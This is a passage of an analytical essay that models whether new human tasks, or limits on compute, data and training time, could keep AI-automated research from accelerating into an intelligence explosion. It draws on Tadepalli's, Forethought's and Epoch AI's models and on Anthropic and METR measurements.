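With k at 1.31, the capability condition holds even if tasks can't substitute for one another at all. With k at 0.52, it holds only if σ is about 0.5 or higher, and with k at 0.34 it fails in every column. The case that human tasks won't be a lasting obstacle is therefore weaker than it appears from the 3.45. Better data on how long research projects take would help settle the question.

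Task length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and much research work has neither. Moving a large program to a new system can take weeks, but software can check each step. Deciding to abandon a research project may take ten minutes, but it may take a year to learn whether the decision was right. If AI struggles with work whose results are hard to check, its time horizon can keep doubling while that part of the human-only share doesn't shrink.

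If people permanently kept 5% of the work for this reason, the ceiling would stop rising and, in Tadepalli's strict sense, no explosion could happen. But progress could still become several times faster. At σ = 0.61, the ceiling would be about 2,200 times what the human staff could produce alone. Forethought's simulations assume that extra research labour brings strongly diminishing returns, and under that assumption a 2,200-fold increase would make progress about ten times as fast. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling would be 72 times the human-only output, and progress would be 3.6 times as fast.

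### A list to which nobody adds

All these calculations, from Amdahl's law to Tadepalli's simulations, use a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that "repair the computer" was not always a task, but they justify a fixed set by treating inventions as new procedures for old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

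Jones and Tonetti also point out that when every task is essential, adding one can easily reduce output. This makes it harder to argue that new human tasks will slow AI research, because firms in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model adopt new tasks to become more productive. An AI company has no reason to add a human step that only slows it down, but it will add one that improves the research enough to justify the delay or that it can't safely do without.

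Checking AI's work is the most plausible example of a step that companies can't do without. Benjamin Jones expects verification tasks to appear wherever a single mistake can ruin a result, with people and AI sharing the work, but adds that AI able to check itself would need less human help. Jones also notes that new research tools may create new human tasks, and cites economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers transformed some of the most important tasks but people still do a large share of the important work. Tadepalli's method would miss this pattern because it measures how quickly AI gets through existing tasks and assumes that no new ones replace them.

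## Telling human bottlenecks from limits of compute, data and time

AI research can fall short of a forecast because people still do essential work, or because everyone is waiting for chips. One way to tell these apart is to imagine that AI could suddenly do every task an AI company's staff do, equally well and at no cost. This would remove any delay caused by relying on people. New human tasks can't be the cause of any delay that remains, because it comes from limits on computing power, data or the time a process takes.

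A shortage can also create human work that isn't itself the bottleneck. A company short of chips may pay staff to ration them among its research teams, but automating this work wouldn't produce more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a simple way to approximate this test by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Answers of 10%, 70% and 100% would point to compute as the bottleneck, while answers of 70%, 10% and 100% would point to labour. Also asking about twice as many AI agents would show whether the missing labour has to be human.

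They also describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, including the cost of chips for experiments. Human labour cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. Extra compute would have helped little there, so human skill was the scarce input, although the agents' results come from a single run.

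### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute.

The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using twice as much compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. The two are substitutes if compute per employee more than doubles, and complements if it rises by less.

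When Whitfill and Wu simply measure the amount of compute, they get an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use six times as much compute per employee. AI researchers could then keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips.

Their other version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, labour and experiments are strict complements, and a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for results.

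The two answers differ because chips became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive every year because training runs grew so fast. Companies bought far more of the cheaper chips, which looks like substitution. But they also kept paying for frontier-sized experiments instead of relying on extra staff.

Neither number is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using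 the wrong ratio could distort both results if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if it stayed constant.

The finding that labour and compute are substitutes is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. Both also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

### A ceiling with no people in it

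If labour and compute are complements, there is a limit to how fast software can improve on fixed hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calculates it with

$$Y=\left(\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ is another way of expressing the elasticity of substitution, since σ = 1/(1−ρ). All three quantities start at 1. If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches

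$$\alpha^{1/\rho}$$

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this comes to 0.5 to the power of −5, or 32. Progress could become at most about 30 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers a company had and however clever they were. The table gives the pace for other values of ρ, with α still at 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
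| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

This calculation includes no human tasks, so the ceiling would be the same if the company had no human staff. It is therefore not evidence that people will remain essential.

The value of α matters a good deal, although Forethought treats it as less important than ρ. If compute had two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would fall from 32 to 7.6.

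Davidson doubts that estimates of ρ from the wider economy apply to AI research. Epoch AI had used an estimate of about −0.4 from American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of roughly six times today's pace. Such estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median researcher. Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Davidson thinks AI researchers could do that in days or weeks.

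Davidson also argues that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same stock of chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics reply that only frontier-sized experiments are informative, and Chan and colleagues note that more efficient algorithms don't allow more of these, because the largest training runs benefit equally. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. Algorithms therefore kept improving even as the number of frontier-sized experiments the world could run fell.

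That is good evidence against the strictest version of the compute limit, but those algorithms improved while training runs were growing. Some advances, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r, the returns to research effort. Forethought's median estimate of r would then fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and progress would slow down even if AI did all the research.

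Cunningham and colleagues give a reason for doubt here too. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. If their hardware were fixed, they might search for algorithms that suit small runs instead.

Finally, Davidson argues that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible, given how much abundant AI labour could do to improve and shrink experiments. This judgement is based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute for training could rise 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

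When compute is short, the human work of choosing the few experiments worth running becomes more valuable. But this is a leftover task, and if AI learned to do it, the chips would still be scarce. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres take roughly two to five years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. Projects already under way keep adding capacity, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The limit therefore loosens steadily, but too slowly to help much with an acceleration that lasts a few months.

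### Data shortages can create human tasks

A company that lacks data may need more text of a kind it already has, better examples of a skill, or examples of a skill missing from its data.

Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 new internet text will probably appear too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress. People can't write fast enough to change that, so the shortage creates little human work. Forethought expects the shortage to matter little for a software intelligence explosion, because better software needs less data as well as less compute to reach the same capabilities.

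Companies have replaced many human examples in mathematics and coding with verifiable feedback. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. The method works less well where the only feedback comes from slow or costly real-world tests, as in parts of biology.

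People still supply demonstrations of skilled work, judgements about quality, and many of the test environments in which AI models practise. OpenAI's Project Mercury, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Bankers have long built such models, but building them to train an AI system is a new task that arose from a shortage of data.

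AI research doesn't depend on financial models, but researchers could do similar work in their own field by recording their screens or building environments for each part of their job. Forethought thinks automating AI research may require such recordings or environments for most of the workflow if skills learned in one environment continue to transfer poorly to others. Good research judgement is a particular gap because there is much less data demonstrating it than there is for coding.

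Producing training examples can be a human bottleneck, since the delay would disappear if AI could produce them itself. But it does little to slow AI research. Many people can do it at once, and a thousand people recording their work for four months would produce about 300 years of experience. The better they do it, the sooner AI can take over the work they recorded. AI can also take over producing the training data, by writing tests and scoring guides, designing environments, or spending a long time on a demonstration to make it better than its usual work.

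Human demonstrations lose much of their value once AI surpasses the best people at a skill. Training environments should stay useful for longer, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Beyond human level, AI must create better data largely through long computation, so a shortage of human work becomes partly a shortage of compute.

Forethought expects this to slow each step of an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. For example, if each step takes 50% longer, successive steps of 4, 3 and 2.25 months become 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months, so each is still shorter than the one before.

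People could even regain an advantage when AI invents new techniques. Current models can use the transformer because they trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. No such material would exist for a technique AI invented last month, and AI currently needs far more examples than a person to learn something new. It could therefore fall below human level at using its own inventions, a disadvantage Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

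Forethought doesn't discuss this as a source of human work, but it is one of the better reasons to expect new tasks that people initially do better than AI. Their lead would last until AI companies generated enough practice material or found ways to train on fewer examples. People would also have to learn new techniques about as fast as AI invented them. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

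### Training runs leave researchers waiting

A long training run delays research without creating much for people to do. Suppose a company starts a 100-day run and can't build the next generation of AI researchers until it ends. If the company hired another thousand people or started another million agents on day 40, the run would still have 60 days left.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not stop progress from accelerating. In its simulations, an explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Forethought finds that, with the 100-day run, the explosion lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme.

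Companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If software becomes four times as efficient, a company can train its next model with twice as much effective compute in 50 days instead of 100. Companies can also keep improving an existing model with further training or better tools instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues consider both workarounds possible but don't know how much either can help.

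Staff monitor a run and repair faults, and agents could take over that work. The run would then need fewer people but take almost as long. How long this limit lasts depends on how quickly companies can shorten their runs, which has little to do with the supply of human labour.

### Counting one delay twice

Forecasters can easily count the same delay twice, once as human labour and again as compute. Suppose a research team takes ten days to produce each finding, with five days spent on work that AI could do almost instantly, three waiting for chips, and two judging the results. If AI takes over the first part, five days remain, and research becomes twice as fast.

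Suppose a forecaster asks the team how much of its time AI couldn't save, and the team answers five days because it includes the wait for chips. The forecaster enters all five as human work, then adds the three-day wait again, for a total of eight days. The predicted speed-up falls from 2 to 1.25. The forecast also overstates the human tasks by a factor of two and a half, so it predicts too large a gain when AI learns to do them.

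The error is harder to spot when it enters through an elasticity. Tadepalli's model includes compute for running AI researchers but none for experiments, so adding a limit on experiments is reasonable. But its baseline σ of 0.61 comes from models of the wider economy that rely on estimates for labour and capital, which may already reflect shortages of equipment. If a forecaster lowers σ from 0.61 to 0.3 because chips are scarce, the ceiling for a human-only share of 10% falls from 367 to 27 times what the staff could produce alone. Adding a separate compute limit would then count the same chip shortage twice.

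Measured speed-ups carry a similar risk. An estimate of how much faster AI progress has become already includes the time companies spent waiting for chips and training runs, so a forecaster should deduct only for shortages that are likely to get worse. If the estimate is instead of how much faster engineers write code, it leaves out most of that waiting, and the forecaster should deduct for it.

Data and compute limits can also overlap. Some algorithms work better with larger training runs, which use more compute and more data, so a forecaster might count the same effect twice by reducing r once for each. Forethought counts the whole effect as a compute limit because it occurs when compute is held fixed, even if data is plentiful.

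Forecasters can avoid these errors by calculating total research labour first and then applying the compute limit once. Suppose people must do 10% of the research tasks and σ between tasks is 0.5, so unlimited AI labour raises total research labour at most 100-fold. If ρ between labour and compute is −0.2, that 100-fold increase makes progress about 6 times as fast. Automating the last human tasks would raise the limit on this speedup to 32-fold. With those human tasks still in place but 100 times as many chips, progress could be 100 times as fast.

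## A worked calculation of how much new human work would be needed

Models of AI research usually keep the list of tasks fixed, but Tadepalli's model can include new tasks if we add one term. The calculation below is an illustration based on that model, not a published result.

Suppose that new research tasks keep appearing which only people can do at first. Each one replaces a task that AI was already doing, so the total amount of work stays the same. AI then learns the new tasks at the same rate as the old ones. The human-only share h changes at the rate

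$$\frac{dh}{dt}=n-a\,h$$

Let a be the rate at which AI takes over human tasks, and n the new human work that appears each year as a fraction of all research work. With Tadepalli's baseline inputs, a is 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or 1.16 a year, continuously compounded. An explosion requires h to shrink at a rate of at least 0.39 × 0.86, or 0.34. New tasks can therefore prevent an explosion without halting automation, because they only have to cancel about 0.83 of the 1.16.

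### New work in proportion to the human work that remains

New tasks may grow out of the work that people still do. Someone who judges experiments may notice that the agents' reports need auditing too, but nobody would notice this if people had left the work entirely to AI. If new tasks arise this way, n is a multiple of h, and the multiple must be at least 0.83 to prevent an explosion.

A company with 100 people doing tasks that AI can't do would have to find 83 full-time jobs' worth of new human work each year. If such tasks make up 20% of all research work, the new work would equal nearly 17% of all research work each year. By comparison, the highest national estimate based on American job titles is 1.2%.

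Even if new human work arrived at a rate of 0.83, AI would keep taking over the research, and the human-only share would fall by 28% a year. The explosion would fail because the ceiling on research output would rise no faster than ideas get harder to find. A rate of 0.4 would only delay the explosion. The human-only share would then take about 25 months to fall from 50% to 10%, compared with 17 months with no new tasks.

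The required rate depends heavily on the other inputs. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), a rate of 0.30 is enough. The value of k, which describes how much research work lies in long tasks, matters even more. If k is based on METR's tasks longer than one hour instead of those longer than four, a rate of 0.13 is enough at σ = 0.61. With the k converted from GDPval, leftover tasks already prevent an explosion, so no new ones are needed. A forecaster who thinks long projects make up much of AI research can therefore predict a slowdown while assuming very little new human work.

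The 0.83 also applies only at the historical pace of progress. In Tadepalli's model, the rates at which AI takes over tasks and ideas get harder to find depend on how fast technology advances, not on how much time passes. If progress doubles in speed, AI takes over human tasks at a rate of 2.33 a year and an explosion requires a net rate of 0.67, so new work must arrive at about 1.66 to prevent one. Anyone who expects new tasks to prevent an explosion therefore has to explain why they would also arrive twice as fast.

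### New work that follows the calendar

Census data measure new work per year, so suppose that new human tasks in AI research add 1.2% of all work each year, however fast AI is advancing. The human-only share, h, falls until AI takes over work only as fast as people gain it, at h = 0.012/1.16, or about 1%. If tasks are strict complements, the ceiling is then about 100 times what the human staff would produce alone, and at σ = 0.61 it is over 100,000 times.

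The new tasks make little difference at first. If people start with 50% of the work, their share after two years is 5.8% with the new tasks and 4.9% without them. After four years it is 1.5% instead of 0.5%, so by then most of the remaining human work is new.

If automation speeds up, this floor falls and new human work does less to slow progress. When AI takes over human tasks twice as fast, the same 1.2% a year of new human work leaves humans doing only 0.5% of the work. At ten times the speed, it leaves them 0.1%.

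New human tasks that arrive at a rate set by calendar time could still end an acceleration that develops slowly. At the historical pace of progress, the human-only share of the work would stop shrinking fast enough for an explosion once it reached about 1.45%. If progress were twice as fast by then, the share could fall to about 0.7% before this happened. The outcome depends on whether progress speeds up before the human-only share falls to one or two per cent.

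The 1.2% is a weak guide because it is based on job titles rather than research tasks. Epoch AI points out that official job descriptions are coarse. O*NET, the standard database of American jobs, lists fifteen tasks for computer research scientists, the first of which is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". New research tasks could appear ten times as fast as new job titles without changing an entry this broad.

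Ten times as much new work would raise the floor to about 10%. The floor would also be higher if new tasks were harder for AI to learn than old ones. If AI took over new tasks at a fifth of the usual rate, new work of 1.2% a year would leave people with about 5% of the work. With the lower k of 0.52 for all tasks, they would keep 2.6%. So a floor of several per cent is quite plausible, though nobody has measured how many new research tasks appear or how long they last.

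### New work that arrives with progress

New tasks might instead come with each technical advance. Every new model needs testing, and every new training method needs someone to work out where it helps. If AI research produces ten times as many advances a year, ten times as many of these tasks appear. New work and automation then speed up together, and the human-only share settles at the same level however fast research moves.

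To keep 10% of the work in human hands, new human tasks must amount to about 11.6% of all research work for each year's worth of progress at the historical pace. If AI makes that much progress in five weeks, the same amount of new human work must appear in those five weeks. The ceiling on research output then stays at 10 times what the human staff would produce alone if tasks are strict complements, and at about 370 times if σ = 0.61. Because the ceiling no longer rises, Tadepalli's condition for an explosion is not met.

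People may not be able to learn new tasks fast enough. At the historical pace, AI takes over an average human task after about ten months, and at ten times that pace, after about a month. Research might have to wait while people learned each new task.

Waiting of this kind lengthens each round of improvement. Ord shows that AI progress can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time between generations of AI rapidly approaches zero. If people must test every generation for two weeks, there can be at most 26 generations a year, which rules out such growth. But each generation can still improve on the last by a larger factor than before, so progress could remain faster than exponential.

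The table compares new work that depends on calendar time with new work that depends on progress. The last three columns give the ceiling as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

| New human tasks, as a share of all research work | Speed of automation | Human-only share settles at | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% a year | Baseline | 1.03% | 97 | 690 | 124,000 |
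| 1.2% a year | Ten times baseline | 0.10% | 970 | 18,500 | 45 million |
| 11.6% a year | Baseline | 10% | 10 | 27 | 367 |
| 11.6% a year | Ten times baseline | 1% | 100 | 720 | 134,000 |
| 11.6% for each year's worth of progress | Any | 10% | 10 | 27 | 367 |

At the baseline speed, 11.6% a year and 11.6% per year's worth of progress give identical results, so data from a period of steady progress can't show which is right. A forecaster who extrapolates from such data has to assume one or the other. The choice matters once automation speeds up. At ten times the baseline speed and σ = 0.61, the ceiling is 134,000 if new tasks follow the calendar and 367 if they follow progress. σ matters just as much, since moving it from 0 to 0.61 raises the ceiling more than 35-fold in every row.

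These ceilings are upper limits, not forecasts. With a human-only share of 1% and σ at 0.61, a company with AI labour worth 1,000 researchers for each human researcher would produce about 960 times as much as its human staff alone, far below the ceiling of 134,000. It would produce 1,001 times as much if AI could do everything, so the remaining human work would reduce its output by only about 4%. If tasks were strict complements, the same company would be limited to 100 times as much.

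If research labour has the same diminishing returns as in Forethought's simulations, a 10% floor limits progress to 2 to 6 times the pace the human staff could manage alone, depending on σ. A 1% floor limits it to 4 to 34 times that pace. A shortage of chips for experiments could lower the limit further.

### Published models that let the work grow

The closest published work to this calculation is *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, which models a whole economy instead of AI research. It uses the same kind of formula for the creation of tasks as for the creation of knowledge. With its baseline settings, making AI ten times as effective directly speeds up both about 2.5-fold, so task creation speeds up with progress. In the simulations, the growing number of tasks raises labour's share of income only slightly, and the ratio of capital to labour affects that share much more.

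That result is of limited use for judging whether new human tasks can slow automated AI research, because the baseline sets σ at 2. At that value no task is essential, so new human tasks can't cap output. A version with σ below 1 and AI researchers in place of the general workforce would be a much better test.

Jones and Tonetti also explored a model in which people invent new kinds of goods whose production requires new tasks. They report that it gives many of the same predictions as their model with a fixed list of tasks but is considerably more complicated, and they leave it to future research.

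A different approach lets human work grow with the amount of work AI does. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides a piece of work into many small decisions. A decision is novel if the AI agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. People have to specify the novel decisions, check the agent's output and correct its mistakes. If a constant fraction of decisions is novel, a project twice as large needs twice as much human effort, however capable the agent is.

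Better agents reduce the human effort needed per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the work. In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel and people put in 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a novel decision. With an agent that makes fewer mistakes and catches most of those it does make, the effort falls to 0.36 units. In another simulation, people put in 1.05 units per decision if the agent can infer nothing about what they want, and 0.06 if it can infer 99% of it. The same staff could then direct about 17 times as much work.

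This is close to the case in which new tasks follow progress, because more AI research always brings more human work. But the proportionality is an assumption, as Liang acknowledges, so the model isn't evidence that people will keep a constant share. It is more useful for showing what could remove that share. Automatic tests can take over much of the checking, and an agent that learns during a project can make later decisions less novel. If the novel fraction is inversely proportional to the number of decisions already made, a project with a million decisions takes only about twice as much specifying as one with a thousand. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely way for the framework to fail.

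Coordination work might also grow with progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that if the supply of AI researchers grows very fast, the scarce input may become dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Coordination methods have mostly kept up in the past, but they would need to improve far more quickly at a company that goes from a thousand AI researchers to a million in a year. However, the paper's example of such a method is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents. Coordination could therefore hold research back without creating more work for people.

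New discoveries can also create work that suits AI better than people. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples from a tree. Agents are cheap and quickly pick the apples they can reach, while people can also reach the higher ones. Each generation of agents brings a jump in progress, then research returns to the pace that people set until a better generation arrives. Progress slows without any new human tasks, because the high apples are existing work that agents can't yet do.

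Cunningham and Shetty note that each human discovery also gives agents new discoveries to make, although their model leaves this out. One of their examples is Muon, a training method from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It cut the training time by 21%. A method like that has settings to tune and code to speed up. Agents can often do this work from the start, and when they can, it adds nothing to n in the calculation above.

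It may be easier to look for the effect of new tasks than to count them. Cunningham and colleagues model a human bottleneck as a weakening link between more capable AI and faster research. They estimate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, must raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by roughly 9% since coding agents launched, and they see evidence that this figure has been rising. If new human tasks were keeping pace with progress and research depended on them, the figure should eventually stop rising and then fall. A shortage of computing power could produce the same pattern.

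## Checking the claim against evidence from AI companies

If new human tasks can slow AI research, the effect should appear first where AI already does much of the research. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has released figures on its own research and let METR examine the company from the inside. New human tasks have appeared there, but AI progress sped up while people were doing them.

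### What happened to code review

From 2021 to 2024, the amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day hardly changed. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. People still had to review the extra code, and their review became a bottleneck.

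The company responded by automating part of the job. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can enter the codebase. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website.

Anthropic launched a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By the middle of 2026, Claude was writing most of the company's code and reviewing all of it. People therefore did the extra review work without Claude's help for less than a year and a half.

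People did not stop reviewing code at that point. Anthropic still described human review as a bottleneck when it announced the automated reviewer's results. The company's engineers had missed the bugs used in the test, so the test shows that AI can add to human review. Before letting people stop reviewing, a company would need to know how many of the bugs they catch would also be caught by the AI.

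Even if the automated reviewer took over a third of the reading, eight times as much code would leave each engineer with 5.3 times as much to read as in 2024. AI would have to take over seven eighths of the reading to bring it back to its 2024 level. A forecaster who records a task as automated as soon as AI starts doing it will therefore underestimate how long that task can slow research.

### New work that manages the agents

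Code review is an existing task that expanded, but *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes work that is closer to being new. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees turned to what the paper calls "meta-work", such as monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing.

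This is the clearest evidence of reinstatement inside an AI company, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agents' output. However, some meta-work reduces the need for further meta-work. Suppose an employee spends 20 hours a week reading agents' output. If the output doubles, reading it all would take 40 hours. But if a new tool lets the employee safely skip three quarters of it, the reading takes 10 hours, less than the original 20.

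Output per person also kept rising while attention was scarce. Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that the employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

The change in the company's hiring is consistent with this. Junior positions now make up a smaller share of its technical hiring, and hiring managers give more weight to autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. Demand for people seems to be moving towards the tasks AI does worst, most of which existed long before the agents.

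AI has also taken on new work directly. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The only new task for a human was supervising Claude, and the engineer who did so estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the work. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done.

### Choosing problems and judging results

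According to Anthropic, people are still better at choosing important problems, telling reliable results from unreliable ones and recognising when to give up on an approach. AI has improved fastest where someone has already made those decisions. The company asks each new model to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

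In a more open-ended project, agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and how much of it each group closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so someone still had to judge how much a high score meant.

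Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a detour that held up the work. It showed various Claude models each session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The judge preferred the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

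Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human could have done better, so these scores don't mean that AI now has better judgement than researchers. In a control set of 127 moments when the human's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The overall win rate depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they go wrong in one decision in ten, a model that wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest would win about 24% overall. If they go wrong in half, it would win 42%.

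The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either score alone, since both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that AI is learning to make the kind of decision that people now keep for themselves. But to follow only the model's better suggestions, someone has to tell them apart from the worse ones, which also takes judgement.

In Anthropic's research on its own employees, staff describe a similar shift, with the set of tasks that need "taste" changing as models improve. Some employees also worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. If that happens, people could become a tighter bottleneck in checking AI's work, or they could hand the checking to AI sooner because they are no longer good at it.

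### From 1% to 26% in five months

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track three things, including the share of research that AI completes. Favaro and Wright (2026) divide the work into 378 categories. They put the share that AI completed with only high-level human supervision at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the rates in Tadepalli's model. The rest of the work fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a continuously compounded rate of about 0.70 a year. At the historical pace of progress, an explosion requires the human-only share to shrink at 0.34 a year. If progress was about twice as fast during those months, as METR estimates, the required rate was about 0.67, almost the same as the measured rate.

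The result is too close to support a forecast. The 74% includes much work that AI does under closer supervision, so it is not the human-only share. Five months is also a short period, and the share may have risen in jumps as new models arrived. If the 378 categories stay the same while the work changes, the figures will leave out new human tasks that fit no category.

An independent test also suggests that AI can do much of the work but not all of it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models scored 65% on average. In an earlier attempt by one of the group's researchers, AI had failed every task. AI that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the human work, because someone has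 to find the errors before fixing them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study offers a more direct test, because it estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time employees at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

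The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger.

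METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If that is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If so, human labour was still scarce enough for extra people to make a large difference.

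Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. At that time, Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code.

The assessment is some evidence against the view that new human tasks will stop progress from accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The pace of progress roughly doubled even though people were still essential. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs of this.

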